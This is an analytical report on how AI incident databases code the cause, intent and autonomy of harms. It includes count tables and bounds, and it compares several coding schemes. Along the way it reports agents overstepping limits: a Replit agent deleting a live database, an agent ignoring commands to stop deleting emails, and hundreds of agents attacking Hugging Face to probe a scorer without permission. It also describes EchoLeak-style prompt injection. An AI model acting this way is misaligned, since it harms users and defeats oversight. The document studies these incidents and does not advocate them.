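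Coders could avoid most of this by asking whether the agent's plan took account of the harm, not just the action. Bankrbot meant to move tokens, but nothing suggests that its plan took account of the theft. OpenClaw's agent had Yue's commands to stop, which are at least some evidence that it took account of the harm. There is too little evidence to tell whether Replit's agent did. At Hugging Face, the agents' reasoning mentioned both the real target and the lack of permission, and hundreds of them attacked anyway. Coders can rarely expect stronger evidence that agents expected harm, so this incident is better coded as AI and Intentional.

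Classifying intent by the principal's goal would make the Hugging Face breach AI and Unintentional, the same as a robotaxi collision. This would accurately reflect what OpenAI wanted, but it would hide the fact that the agents kept going after recognising that they had no permission, which is what alarmed people most.

It is not clear which goal the tracker's language model uses. Of these four incidents, only Replit's has published codes on the AIID. Its intent code, Unintentional, could mean that the model used Lemkin's goal or that it classed the agent's action as a mistake. Codes for the Hugging Face breach would be more informative, because the two goals lead to different codes for it. The table lists the defensible codes for each incident, except for timing.

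| Case | Principal's aim | Agent's action | Possible codes | Published code on the AIID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, Incident 1152 | Lemkin wanted to build software without losing data | Deleted a live database during a freeze | By Lemkin's goal: AI, Unintentional. By the agent's goal: AI, Intentional if its plan predicted the loss, otherwise AI, Unintentional | AI, Unintentional |
| OpenClaw, Incident 1542 | Yue wanted suggestions for tidying her inbox and a veto over deletions | Began deleting emails without approval and ignored commands to stop | By Yue's goal: AI, Unintentional. By the agent's goal: AI, Intentional | None found |
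| Grok and Bankrbot, Incident 1556 | The companies wanted to serve their customers | Sent about $200,000 in tokens on an outsider's instruction | By the outsider's goal: Human, Intentional. By the companies' goal: AI, Unintentional. By Bankrbot's goal: AI, Intentional | None found |
| Hugging Face, Incident 1604 | OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill in a sealed environment | About 700 agents attacked a real company, mainly to learn how the scorer worked | By OpenAI's goal: AI, Unintentional, or Human, Unintentional if its safeguards were the main cause. By the agents' goal: AI, Intentional | None found |

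## What the codes do to counts of misuse and autonomy

The AI Incident Database (AIID) shows no MIT codes for the OpenClaw, Bankrbot or Hugging Face incidents, so those disputes do not yet affect its totals. The totals are still hard to interpret, because the share of AI harm that appears as misuse or as autonomous behaviour depends on which field a reader uses.

### Totals by field

The table gives the totals on the AI Incident Database's page of MIT codes in July 2026. The database showed the same figures in August.

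| Field | Code | Incidents | Share of 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 699 | 71% |
| Entity | Human | 281 | 28% |
| Entity | Other | 8 | 1% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| Intent | Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| Intent | Other | 12 | 1% |
| Timing | Post-deployment | 958 | 97% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 22 | 2% |
| Timing | Other | 8 | 1% |
| Domain | Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
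| Domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Domain | Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| Domain | Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Domain | Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| Domain | The two remaining domains (by subtraction) | 40 | 4% |

A reader could estimate how much AI harm is misuse from the Human code (28%), the malicious-actors domain (29%) or the Intentional code (42%). The first two are almost the same size but need not contain the same incidents. A lawyer who carelessly files invented citations could get the Human code without being a malicious actor, and a deepfake scam could fall in the malicious-actors domain with AI coded as its entity.

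The Intentional total is the largest partly because the definition covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Even if every incident in the malicious-actors domain is Intentional, 133 Intentional incidents belong to other domains.

Incidents coded both Human and Intentional would best match misuse. The totals do not show how many there are, and in principle the number could be anything from 0 to 281.

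The figures for autonomous behaviour vary much more. The AI code covers 71% of incidents, but it includes any harm that the sources attribute mainly to a system, such as a chatbot's false answer to a single question. The narrowest count would include only subdomains 7.1 and 7.2, which cover AI systems with their own goals or dangerous capabilities. Subdomain 7.3 accounts for 253 of the safety domain's 261 incidents, so 7.1 and 7.2 together have at most eight, or less than 1% of the coded incidents.

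Neither figure measures autonomy. A robotaxi makes many decisions without a person, while a chatbot that invents a quotation makes hardly any, but the natural codes for both are AI and Unintentional.

### At least 127 incidents are both AI and Intentional

The AIID's page gives marginal counts, the totals for one field at a time. It has no cross-tabulation, which would count incidents by entity and intent together. But the marginal counts do set a minimum for one combination. Of the 416 Intentional incidents, at most 281 can have Human as the entity and at most 8 can have Other, because those are all the incidents with these codes. The rest must be AI:

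416 − 281 − 8 = 127

Only one cross-tabulation gives exactly 127:

| | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 281 | 0 | 0 | 281 |
| AI | 127 | 560 | 12 | 699 |
| Other entity | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 416 | 560 | 12 | 988 |

In this version, humans never cause AI incidents by accident, which is hard to believe. Each Human or Other incident that is not Intentional adds one to the count of incidents that are both AI and Intentional. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's catalogue of possible risks, about 40% of human-caused risks are not Intentional. If the same share applied to human-caused incidents, about 240 incidents would be both AI and Intentional.

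At least 13% of the coded incidents are AI-and-Intentional, compared with roughly 8% of the catalogued risks. These incidents must also differ in content from the AI-and-Intentional risks. Most of those risks come from subdomains 7.1 and 7.2, but the two subdomains hold at most eight incidents, so at least 119 of the AI-and-Intentional incidents fall outside them.

Many of them are probably ordinary frauds and forgeries whose sources describe what the AI-made material did but never identify the person behind it. The titles of the 27 scam incidents in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 show how this could happen. In 13 of them, the grammatical subject is a deepfake, other AI-made media or an AI platform. For example, a deepfake of the Irish prime minister "reportedly promoted" an investment scam. Only seven have scammers or a scam network as the subject, and the other seven mostly begin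 with a victim or an impersonated person.

The language model reads the full reports, but many reporters don't know who made a deepfake. In those cases, the model may find only the video when it looks for the entity "presented as the main cause."

Other incidents in the group could involve products working as designed. Motive's AI dashcams, for instance, allegedly collected truck drivers' biometric data without consent. A coder might code the entity as AI, because the cameras did the collecting, and the intent as Intentional, because collecting data was their purpose. Yet the case involves neither a criminal using someone else's AI tool nor an AI system pursuing a hostile aim.

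Researchers could determine the number without recoding any incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's charts let users filter incidents by one field and view them by another, so selecting AI as the entity and viewing by intent would give the tracker's own count. The written findings beside the charts give only the totals for each field separately.

### How far contested incidents can move a total

Suppose coders agree about most of a set of N incidents but could reasonably label D of them either Human or AI. Let H be the number they agree are Human. The Human share then ranges from H/N, if they label all the contested incidents AI, to (H + D)/N, if they label them all Human. The rule for contested incidents can therefore change the Human share by at most D/N.

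Atherton's summer batch of 148 incidents includes 11 in his group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. If all 11 were contested and everything else were clear, the choice of rule could change the batch's Human share by at most 11/148, or 7.4 percentage points. The same 11 would change the Human share of the 1,600 incidents in the AI Incident Tracker by at most 0.7 points.

This is only an illustration, because the group is mixed. It includes the OpenClaw and Hugging Face incidents, in which nobody ordered the harm, and a security company's AI-assisted threat report that allegedly led to the blocking of another firm's web domains. Judging by the titles, only two of the 11 look much like crimes people delegated to AI: the JADEPUFFER ransomware attack and an attack on an Amazon cloud account in which someone reportedly used "AI-assisted workflows" for extortion. Those two alone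 could change the batch's Human share by 1.4 points.

D is hard to measure more precisely. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the tracker's core fields do not explicitly record agent mechanisms, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that databases built on news reports mostly capture high-level information. Some incidents recorded as scams may therefore be delegated operations that no one has identified.

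Incidents coded as both AI and Intentional could change the counts much more than the agent cases. If coders applied a stricter reading and attributed just 127 of these incidents to the people behind them, the Human share on the AIID's page would rise from 28% to 41%. Coders would have to move 210 incidents from AI to Human before Human became the more common code. For now, how the tracker codes deepfakes probably affects the split between Human and AI more than how it codes agents.

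Recoding a single incident can noticeably change the count in a rare category. The malicious-actors domain has 283 incidents, of which 193 are coded as fraud and scams and 84 as disinformation and surveillance. That leaves six for cyberattacks and weapons, assuming the model always assigned a subdomain within the domain. The GTG-1002 hacking campaign is currently coded under disinformation and surveillance. Moving it to the cyberattacks and weapons subdomain would change that subdomain's share of all incidents by only 0.1 points but increase its count by a sixth.

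Subdomains 7.1 and 7.2 are equally sensitive, with at most eight incidents between them. Reclassifying four cases like Replit's would increase that count by at least half. A few coding decisions could therefore create or erase a trend in recorded incidents of AI systems acting against their users' goals.

### Plain mistakes by the model

The D/N bound applies to cases that careful people could code either way. A language model also miscodes clear cases, and these errors do not simply cancel out.

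*RiskNet*, which applies the MIT axes to news from around the world, gives some idea of how common such mistakes might be. Experts checked and corrected a model's codes for 2,285 incidents, and the researchers then tested several models on a fifth of them. Models given only a prompt coded the entity correctly 65 to 69% of the time, compared with 80 to 82% for models trained on the corrected examples.

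Suppose a model labels the entity correctly 80% of the time, whether the true cause is a human or an AI system. If humans caused 14% of incidents, the model will correctly label 80% of those as Human, or about 11% of the total. It will also mislabel 20% of the other 86% as Human, or about 17% of the total. The published Human share will be about 28%, twice the true figure, because AI causes are more common and the same error rate therefore moves more incidents from AI to Human than from Human to AI.

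If the model is right 90% of the time, a published share of 28% corresponds to a true share of about 23%. In general, if *a* is the accuracy and *p* the published share, the true share is:

(*p* − (1 − *a*)) / (2*a* − 1)

These error rates are hypothetical for the tracker, which uses different models and has not published a separate figure for entity codes. The formula also assumes equal accuracy on both kinds of case. If the model often codes the cause as AI when a scammer used a deepfake, the true Human share could be above 28%. The pilot validation study was too small to provide separate error rates for human and AI causes, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

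### Growing autonomy that looks like growing misuse

The rule for delegated operations will matter more if such operations become common. Suppose a database records 100 incidents in its first year: 40 crimes that people commit with AI tools and 60 accidents that AI systems cause. The table shows two possible second years. In one, criminals delegate 30 of their usual 40 crimes to agents. In the other, they commit the usual 40 themselves, and agents make another 30 crimes easy enough to attempt.

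| | First year | Second year, agents take over old crimes | Second year, agents add new crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes people commit with AI tools | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Crimes people delegate to agents | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Accidents | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Human share if delegated crime counts as Human | 40% | 40% | 54% |
| Human share if delegated crime counts as AI | 40% | 10% | 31% |

The first rule codes all delegated harm as Human. If agents take over old crimes, the chart does not change, even though agents now carry out three quarters of the crime. If agents add new crimes, the Human share rises from 40% to 54%. A reader would correctly conclude that misuse is growing, since people wanted all 70 crimes. But the reader could not tell that agents carried out every additional crime, and might recommend tougher policing of deepfake tools when limits on what agents can do would address the increase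 directly.

The opposite rule, counting delegated crime as AI, can also mislead. Under it, the Human share falls to 10% or 31% in the two versions of the second year. This looks like a decline in misuse, but the number of crimes people wanted has stayed the same or risen by 75%.

This has already happened on a smaller scale with Claude. The GTG-1002 campaign was more autonomous than the crimes in Anthropic's earlier report, but a chart of the causal codes cannot show that difference.

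### What drives the rise in Human and Intentional incidents

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's trends page, the share of Intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share with a human cause. The MIT AI Risk Initiative puts the Intentional share at about half of all incidents. An older page, the Repository's *Risk Classification Overview*, puts it at 51% and reports that malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those in 2025.

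Coding delegated crimes as Human probably explains little of these increases. The rise began in 2021, well before the reports of delegated hacking in 2025. Around half of the incidents involve systems that generate images, voices or video, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. A video generator produces what someone asks for and has little autonomy.

Much of the malicious-actor count is fraud. On the older page, 329 of the 426 malicious-actor incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Those figures imply a total of about 1,200 incidents. If fraud, scams and targeted manipulation are excluded, malicious actors account for about 11% of the remaining incidents, and the AIID's newer totals give the same share. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, very few of the malicious-actor incidents from the last three years are cyberattacks.

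Between May 2025 and July 2026, the malicious actors domain on the AI Incident Database's page of MIT codes grew from 157 incidents to 283, and the fraud subdomain grew from 105 to 193. The five largest domains together gained 159 incidents, of which 126 were in the malicious actors domain.

Over the same 14 months, the number of incidents under lack of capability or robustness went from 252 to 253. A category's share can fall just because other categories are growing, so the decline that the MIT AI Risk Repository reports in this category's share doesn't necessarily mean that AI systems are becoming more reliable. The safety domain went down from 270 incidents to 261, so somebody must have recoded, merged or removed some records.

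Reported trends can also change between versions of a page. The MIT AI Risk Repository's earlier *Timeline* page listed false or misleading information as another category whose share had clearly risen since 2022. The current page omits that claim.

The tracker's larger collection also affects its share of Intentional incidents. If its codes match those on the AIID's page for the 988 incidents they share, about 384 of its other 612 incidents (63%) must be Intentional for its overall figure to reach half. That is well above the 42% on the AIID's page.

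It is harder to establish whether deepfake fraud is growing as fast as the number of records about it. In his roundup for November 2025 to January 2026, Atherton calls impersonation for profit the largest and most repetitive thread among 108 new incidents. Five of the records he cites are variations on scams using Elon Musk's name or face. This could reflect a boom in fraud, more reporting, or an editor's willingness to give each variation its own ID, and probably reflects all three.

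*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tries to separate some of these explanations. It treats a raw count as the product of how often people report incidents, how widely they use the systems and how often each use causes harm. The data on deepfake scams and cyberattacks were too poor to classify either trend with this approach. The paper notes that attackers don't disclose their attacks and that failed attacks go unreported, so nobody knows how many people the attackers tried to harm.

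### Which incidents people notice

All these percentages describe recorded incidents. For an incident to be counted, someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The report must then reach the database and fall within its scope. The monitoring framework paper argues that the biases at each stage multiply. Dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is likely to be counted, while slow or diffuse harm to people in a remote place is not. Atherton told TIME that all the world's reporting covers only a fraction of the AI harms people experience.

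These filters can distort the split between misuse and accidents much more than the treatment of agents does. If 30% of all AI harms are misuse, but a misuse case is twice as likely as an accident to be reported, misuse will make up 46% of the records. This 16-point distortion is more than twice the maximum effect of recoding the whole agent group in the summer batch.

There are reasons to expect a difference of this kind, though its direction is uncertain. A deepfake of a famous politician is made to be seen by the public, whereas a company may tell nobody when its AI agent deletes company files. But a successful fraud by an agent might leave no sign that AI was involved.

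Editors' choices, such as Atherton's search for cases from Kosovo, have effects of a similar size. Judging by the titles and the people mentioned in them, 15 of the 148 incidents in the summer batch come from Kosovo, more than the entire agent group. These include 14 of the 25 incidents of political influence. If half the batch had a human cause, including all the Kosovo incidents, leaving those incidents out would reduce the Human share from 50% to 44%.

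Other searches have the opposite effect. The same batch has 11 robotaxi incidents, most of which would naturally be coded as AI and Unintentional, and Atherton says the autonomous vehicle cluster also partly reflects what he researched.

Editors also add incidents from earlier years. The AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for February to April includes deepfakes of Croatian public figures from 2023 and 2024. Since each record keeps the date of the incident, the misuse totals for those years can grow long after someone first charts them.

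*RiskNet* shows how much the mix of incidents can vary with the collection method. It sorted 54,386 groups of news reports using the MIT domains. Cyberattacks and weapons made up 18% of its incidents, compared with under 1% on the AIID's page, while fraud made up 12%, compared with 20%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because *RiskNet* uses a different model and can give an incident several domains. But about two thirds of its event reports come from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news, so some of the gap must be due to what journalists and data sellers chose to cover.

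### One record, thirty targets

The number of harms behind each record varies widely. In Atherton's winter batch of 108 incidents, the GTG-1002 campaign against roughly 30 organisations is one incident, and so is a Florida couple's loss of $45,000 to a fake Elon Musk. If each target had its own record, the campaign would make up 22% of the batch instead of 1%. If only successful intrusions counted, the campaign would account for only a handful of records.

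The same batch has one record for deepfake adverts that defrauded 5,000 Swedish investors and one for Waymo vehicles that passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Counting victims would make the Swedish fraud far larger than almost every other entry, while counting events would turn the Waymo record into at least 19 AI-caused incidents.

The monitoring framework paper has a striking example of how the choice of unit can change a trend. Its researchers looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among users in the United States:

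| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 |
| Harms described in those records | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in those OECD entries, after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |

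The number of AIID records rose sixfold, while the number of harms in them rose at least 5,000-fold, almost entirely because of two records about broad patterns. The researchers' estimate of harmful conversations rose by only about 70%, and the share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Someone could use this table to argue either that chatbots had become far more dangerous or that they had become considerably safer.

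Unlike the AIID, the OECD's monitor uses software to group news stories within a four-day window, so a story that returns after a week can become a second incident. The OECD now lists about 17,600 incidents and hazards, around ten times the number in the AIID. It also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention.

Automated grouping can also merge too many reports. *RiskNet* first tried a rule that merged two reports if each matched a third, which put more than 260,000 reports into one "incident". A stricter rule divided nearly the same set of reports into the 54,386 groups.

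Selection and counting units therefore look like bigger problems at present than the coding of delegated operations. Doubling the reporting rate for misuse distorted the Human share by 16 points. Delegation could distort it that much only if contested cases made up at least 16% of the records. The whole agent group, which includes different kinds of cases, made up 7.4% of the summer batch.

Trends are a partial exception. The monitoring framework paper argues that a stable bias largely cancels out when researchers compare periods. For instance, if journalists always miss the same proportion of accidents, year-to-year changes can still be informative. But the error from a fixed rule about delegation would not cancel out, because it grows as delegation becomes more common. If contested cases rose from 1% to 10% of records in three years and coders labeled them all Human, up to nine percentage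 points of any rise in the Human share could come from the spread of agents.

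## Schemes that record role, autonomy and cause separately

An incident database can record both a fraudster and the AI agent he used, with separate fields for who acted, how independently the agent worked, and what triggered the event. Several research groups have built schemes like this, some for incidents already in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The largest covers about 700 incidents. The schemes differ on what counts as a role or a cause.

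### Who acted in the Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* catalogues 487 agent-related events that came to light between 2022 and early September 2026. Its builders searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needed a source they could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. They set aside another 52 leads without such support.

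Every record has one of four values for causal role. A separate field records whether anyone suffered a real consequence, called "realised harm". A successful attack on a live product that hurt nobody counts only as a demonstration.

| Causal role | What happened | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | The agent took the consequential step | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| AI as target | Someone attacked or exposed the AI system | 69 | 29 (42%) |
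| Human acted on output | A person took the step, relying on what the AI produced | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Elicitation only | Someone got a response out of a system and nothing more | 2 | 0 |

"Agent acted" is a narrower claim than the MIT code "AI" because it doesn't imply that the agent was the main cause. If an attacker plants an instruction to fetch a web page and an AI office assistant follows it with no further human choice, the agent still acted.

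The trigger field records the attacker's role and sorts events into eight families: direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, malicious components, conventional software vulnerabilities, misuse, the physical environment, autonomous action with no adversary, and "other". An agent that robs someone on its principal's orders can therefore be classified as both "agent acted" and "misuse", a combination the MIT entity axis cannot record.

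None of the fields the paper describes records intent. The trigger field partly captures intent by distinguishing events that an adversary set off from events that nobody set off. But it doesn't distinguish an agent that misjudged a command from one that recognised it had no permission and went ahead. The Replit deletion and the Hugging Face breach would probably have the same trigger.

The registry also has a field that can give the same code to harm someone ordered and harm no one ordered. The builders matched their records to ten risks for agents listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. One of these risks, "Rogue Agents", covers agents that behave harmfully outside their intended function or authorised scope, "including adversary-operated agent use". An agent obeying a hacker and an agent defying its own user could therefore both receive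 this code. Records can have several OWASP codes, and those within the list's scope have about two each, so the other codes may distinguish such cases.

The catalogue omits deepfakes, biased outputs and most cases where someone only tricks a chatbot into saying something forbidden. It would exclude most of the AIID's fraud records, so its percentages are not comparable with the AIID's.

### How far contested roles can move a result

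The builders flagged 113 records, or 23% of the catalogue, as debatable on causal role. This gives some idea of how often coders of agent incidents face a hard choice. If every flagged record could go either way, the agent acted in between 315 (65%) and 428 (88%) of the 487 events.

*The Agent Incident Registry* reports a related test of how the contested records affect the share of agent-acted events that did real harm. Counting every contested record without harm as agent-acted and assigning every contested record with harm to another role gives the lowest possible share. Reversing these assignments gives the highest.

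| Treatment of contested records | Agent-acted records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coded | 380 | 124 | 33% |
| Leave them all out | 315 | 100 | 32% |
| Count only the harmless ones as agent-acted | About 372 | 100 | 27% |
| Count only the harmful ones as agent-acted | About 371 | About 156 | 42% |

The paper gives the percentages but not the approximate counts, which are derived from its other figures. Of the 113 contested records, 65 are coded as agent-acted, and 24 of those involved harm. For the bounds to be 27% and 42%, between 29 and 34 of the other 48 records, which have different roles, must also have involved harm. The table assumes 32.

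The range from 27% to 42% shows the results possible if the contested labels were all resolved in the most extreme way, which is very unlikely, rather than a margin of error. Leaving those labels out barely changes the result, so the builders' choices on hard cases don't seem to have driven it. Readers cannot make the same check on the MIT codes on the AIID's pages, because those codes have no flag for debatable cases.

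### Autonomy and how events come to light

The registry has four levels of autonomy: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. Coders choose the highest level of independent action in the event and ignore the product's marketing. Replit's agent is coded as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a coding task its user had set. A bot that chose and published its own posts in a continuous loop, with nobody approving them, is coded as fully autonomous.

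In 336 records, the agent acted and was a generative AI system. Among these, the share with realised harm rises with autonomy, from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. This difference alone doesn't show that more autonomous agents are more dangerous.

The figures don't support that conclusion, because records at different levels tend to come from different sources. Some describe real-world attacks or failures with no adversary. Others describe vulnerabilities that researchers reported to the vendor or attacks that researchers demonstrated. Researchers usually try to find a weakness before it hurts anyone, so their records rarely include harm. The table adds up the published counts for each level.

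| Autonomy | Records | From attacks in use or failures with no adversary | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Approval-gated copilot | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The last two columns rise almost together. Researchers supplied 76 of the 83 assistant records, and only one of those 76 involved harm. The low figure for assistants therefore mostly reflects how many people test office software for weaknesses.

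The builders also calculated what the shares would be if every autonomy level had the same mix of routes to disclosure. This adjustment removes most of the pattern. Across the full catalogue, the harm share becomes 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. The copilot figure is especially uncertain because it depends on groups of one or two records.

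This adjustment doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless either. Events often come to public attention because they caused harm, so holding the route constant could hide part of a real effect. The catalogue also doesn't count the agents that ran without incident, so nobody could calculate a rate of harm from it.

### Gaps in the registry's evidence

One curator assigned or settled the initial labels. A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the existing labels. A reviewer who sees the label "agent acted" may accept it even if he would have chosen a different one on his own. The builders acknowledge that this was not independent coding and report no agreement statistic.

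Many fields are also largely empty. The sources don't establish what happened to any safeguards in 390 of the 487 records, and the agent's level of access to tools is unknown in every record. The trigger is "other" in 113 records, which is also the number of debatable roles, apparently by coincidence. Adding a field to a schema doesn't help much if journalists and security researchers never report the information needed to fill it.

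A few prolific sources have a large influence. One security researcher's website supplies 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis, none of them with realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%.

The registry's authors work for Anaconda and disclose that it sells agent-security products. This gives the company an interest in how dangerous agents appear and which dangers seem most pressing. The authors plan a corrections process independent of Anaconda, but it was not yet running when they froze the data. Outsiders can still use the retrievable quotations to check individual records.

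### CSET's fields for autonomy and intended harm

The AIID itself has had optional fields for autonomy and intended harm for years. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed them as part of a taxonomy of AI harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page defines three levels of autonomy, numbered from the most autonomous to the least:

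- **Autonomy1**: the system works on its own, and nobody supervises it or steps in while it runs.
- **Autonomy2**: the system makes its own decisions, but a person can watch them and overrule them as they happen.
- **Autonomy3**: the system only supplies information, and a person decides whether to act on it.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page describes a field for how autonomously the technology operated at the time of the incident. Two annotators classify each incident independently, and others then review their work.

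Another field records whether someone intentionally developed or deployed the AI to perform the harm. If so, the annotator also records whether the reported harm was the expected one. This distinction would suit the invented pension fraud, in which the fraudster expected the theft but not the frozen pension.

The question covers systems that someone "developed or deployed" to do harm, but its definition covers only a system that "was designed to do harm". A general-purpose agent that a fraudster deploys fits the question but not the definition, so the answer for a crime delegated to an AI agent depends on which wording the annotator follows.

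CSET records causation separately. Its scheme requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm, and annotators answer yes, no or maybe to whether that link exists. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) explain in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* that the AI's own functioning must be linked to the harm, and that the harm would not have occurred without the AI. It isn't enough for the AI to be part of a larger system that caused harm. An annotator can answer yes and also record that a person intended the harm, without deciding whether the AI or the person mattered more.

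The taxonomy's main weakness is its coverage. CSET applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and has since stopped, so it has not classified any of the agent incidents discussed in earlier sections, which all happened later.

CSET's more recent work combines cause and intent again. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) uses the earlier annotations to derive six ways AI leads to harm, then checks them against a random set of 200 incidents from the AIID.

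| Intentional harm | Unintentional harm |
|---|---|
| Harm by design: the developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | AI failures: the system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased |
| AI misuse: a user does harm with a system that was not built for it | Failures of human oversight: people and the system fail as a team |
| Attacks on AI systems: a cyberattack changes what the system does | Integration harm: using the system in a particular setting has harmful side effects |

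The categories distinguish between the people who might intend harm, which helps in deciding whom to regulate. Hackers who redirect someone else's agent have their own category, whereas the MIT causal codes group them with all other malicious users. But "AI misuse" covers both a crime that someone delegates to an agent and a fake voice recording. The autonomy field, which could have separated these two cases, is not part of this list.

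Hoffmann acknowledges that the scheme is a simplification, since intentionality is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard between the extremes, and several mechanisms can operate at once. In borderline cases she assumes that the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This rule keeps the coding consistent, but it puts every doubtful case in the unintentional half of the table.

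### Known and potential causes

The AIID's Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) addresses the problem that outsiders seldom know why an AI system failed. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) let annotators attach several technical causes to an incident and mark each as "known" or "potential". A known cause almost certainly contributed to the failure, and a potential cause probably did. Annotators can also add passages that support a label and a note explaining their reasoning.

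Annotators listed an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident for the first 41 incidents. They also labeled each system's goals and technology, and marked slightly more than half of all their labels as only potential. These experts were reading news reports and evidently had to infer a great deal.

Labelling causes as known or potential lets a researcher report a range. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists "generalization failure", which broadly means that a system performs poorly in situations unlike its training, as a known cause of 68 incidents and a potential cause of 24. The count therefore ranges from 68 to 92, assuming no incident has both labels. The "Other" value on the MIT entity axis doesn't allow researchers to calculate a similar range.

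GMF covers only technical causes, so it cannot record a fraudster as the cause of an incident. If a fraudster's AI agent does exactly what he asks, the only technical failure an annotator can record may be that the developer's safeguards did not stop it, which would make a serious crime look like a minor fault in a filter.

### Causes in a chain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* borrows from the investigation of industrial and aviation accidents, in which analysts look for a series of contributing causes. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups, and a single incident can have causes in all of them:

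- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data, its training methods, the developer's standing instructions and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion, such as a vague request, excessive access to tools or a web page with hidden commands.
- **Cognitive errors** are faults in how the agent notices information, understands it, decides what to do or carries out the decision. The term describes observable behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

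The paper applies the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The system factor was scaffolding that did not filter out the malicious instructions or the resulting leak. The contextual factor was the attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read.

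The cognitive error is less clear. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The difference matters when judging intent by the agent's own goal, but public information doesn't show which happened.

To find out, investigators would need the agent's activity logs and written reasoning, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools the agent could use. News reports almost never include these. The framework is therefore better suited to a regulator or a company than to volunteers coding press coverage. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach, for example, had transcripts of the agents' reasoning, so they could say much more about motive than the AIID's sources on Replit.

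Such evidence may not last either. The paper notes that Anthropic ordinarily stored prompts and responses for 30 days, or for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. It had agreements with some customers to store nothing by default.

The framework also lacks a factor for delegated crime. Its detailed list includes unclear instructions, poisoned data and vulnerable tools, but not a principal who wants to hurt people. An analyst would have to record a criminal's order as part of the task, alongside requests that were merely vague.

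### Autonomy as the role people played

Wang and colleagues judge autonomy by what the people around an agent were doing when it failed. They drew 695 incidents from the AIID and from AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies. They classed 453 as low autonomy, meaning that a person directed the work or took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent took the lead, and people only delegated the task, approved its proposals or observed the results. The same product can fall into either group, depending on how someone was using it.

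Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents to test their agreement. Their kappa for autonomy was 0.95, which is close to perfect. Coders can apparently identify a broad band of autonomy from public reports, at least if they developed the codebook together, as these two did over more than 16 rounds. Outsiders might agree less often.

The bands are also very broad. An agent counts as highly autonomous whether its user approves a plan in advance or reads a summary afterwards, although only the first user had a chance to prevent the harm.

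The researchers also sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, and an incident could have several. All 12 appeared in both autonomy bands. One was boundary violations, in which an agent oversteps what its user delegated. At low autonomy, an image tool lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. At high autonomy, an agent asked to find cheap eggs bought a dozen for about $31.

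Some modes were much more common in one band:

| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 |
| Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 49 | 5 |

No failure mode appeared in only one autonomy band, so a database that records only the type of failure cannot show how autonomous the agent was. This finding is limited because the researchers derived the modes from a collection dominated by low-autonomy cases, and they acknowledge that a different collection might have produced different categories. The highly autonomous incidents are also mostly recent, so some differences between the bands may reflect newer products rather than greater autonomy.

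Wang and colleagues list five facts that neither the AIID nor AIAAIC records:

- the level of autonomy at which the agent ran
- how many actions separated the last human input from the harm
- whether there was a checkpoint at which a person could intervene
- whether anyone could undo the outcome
- who bore the harm

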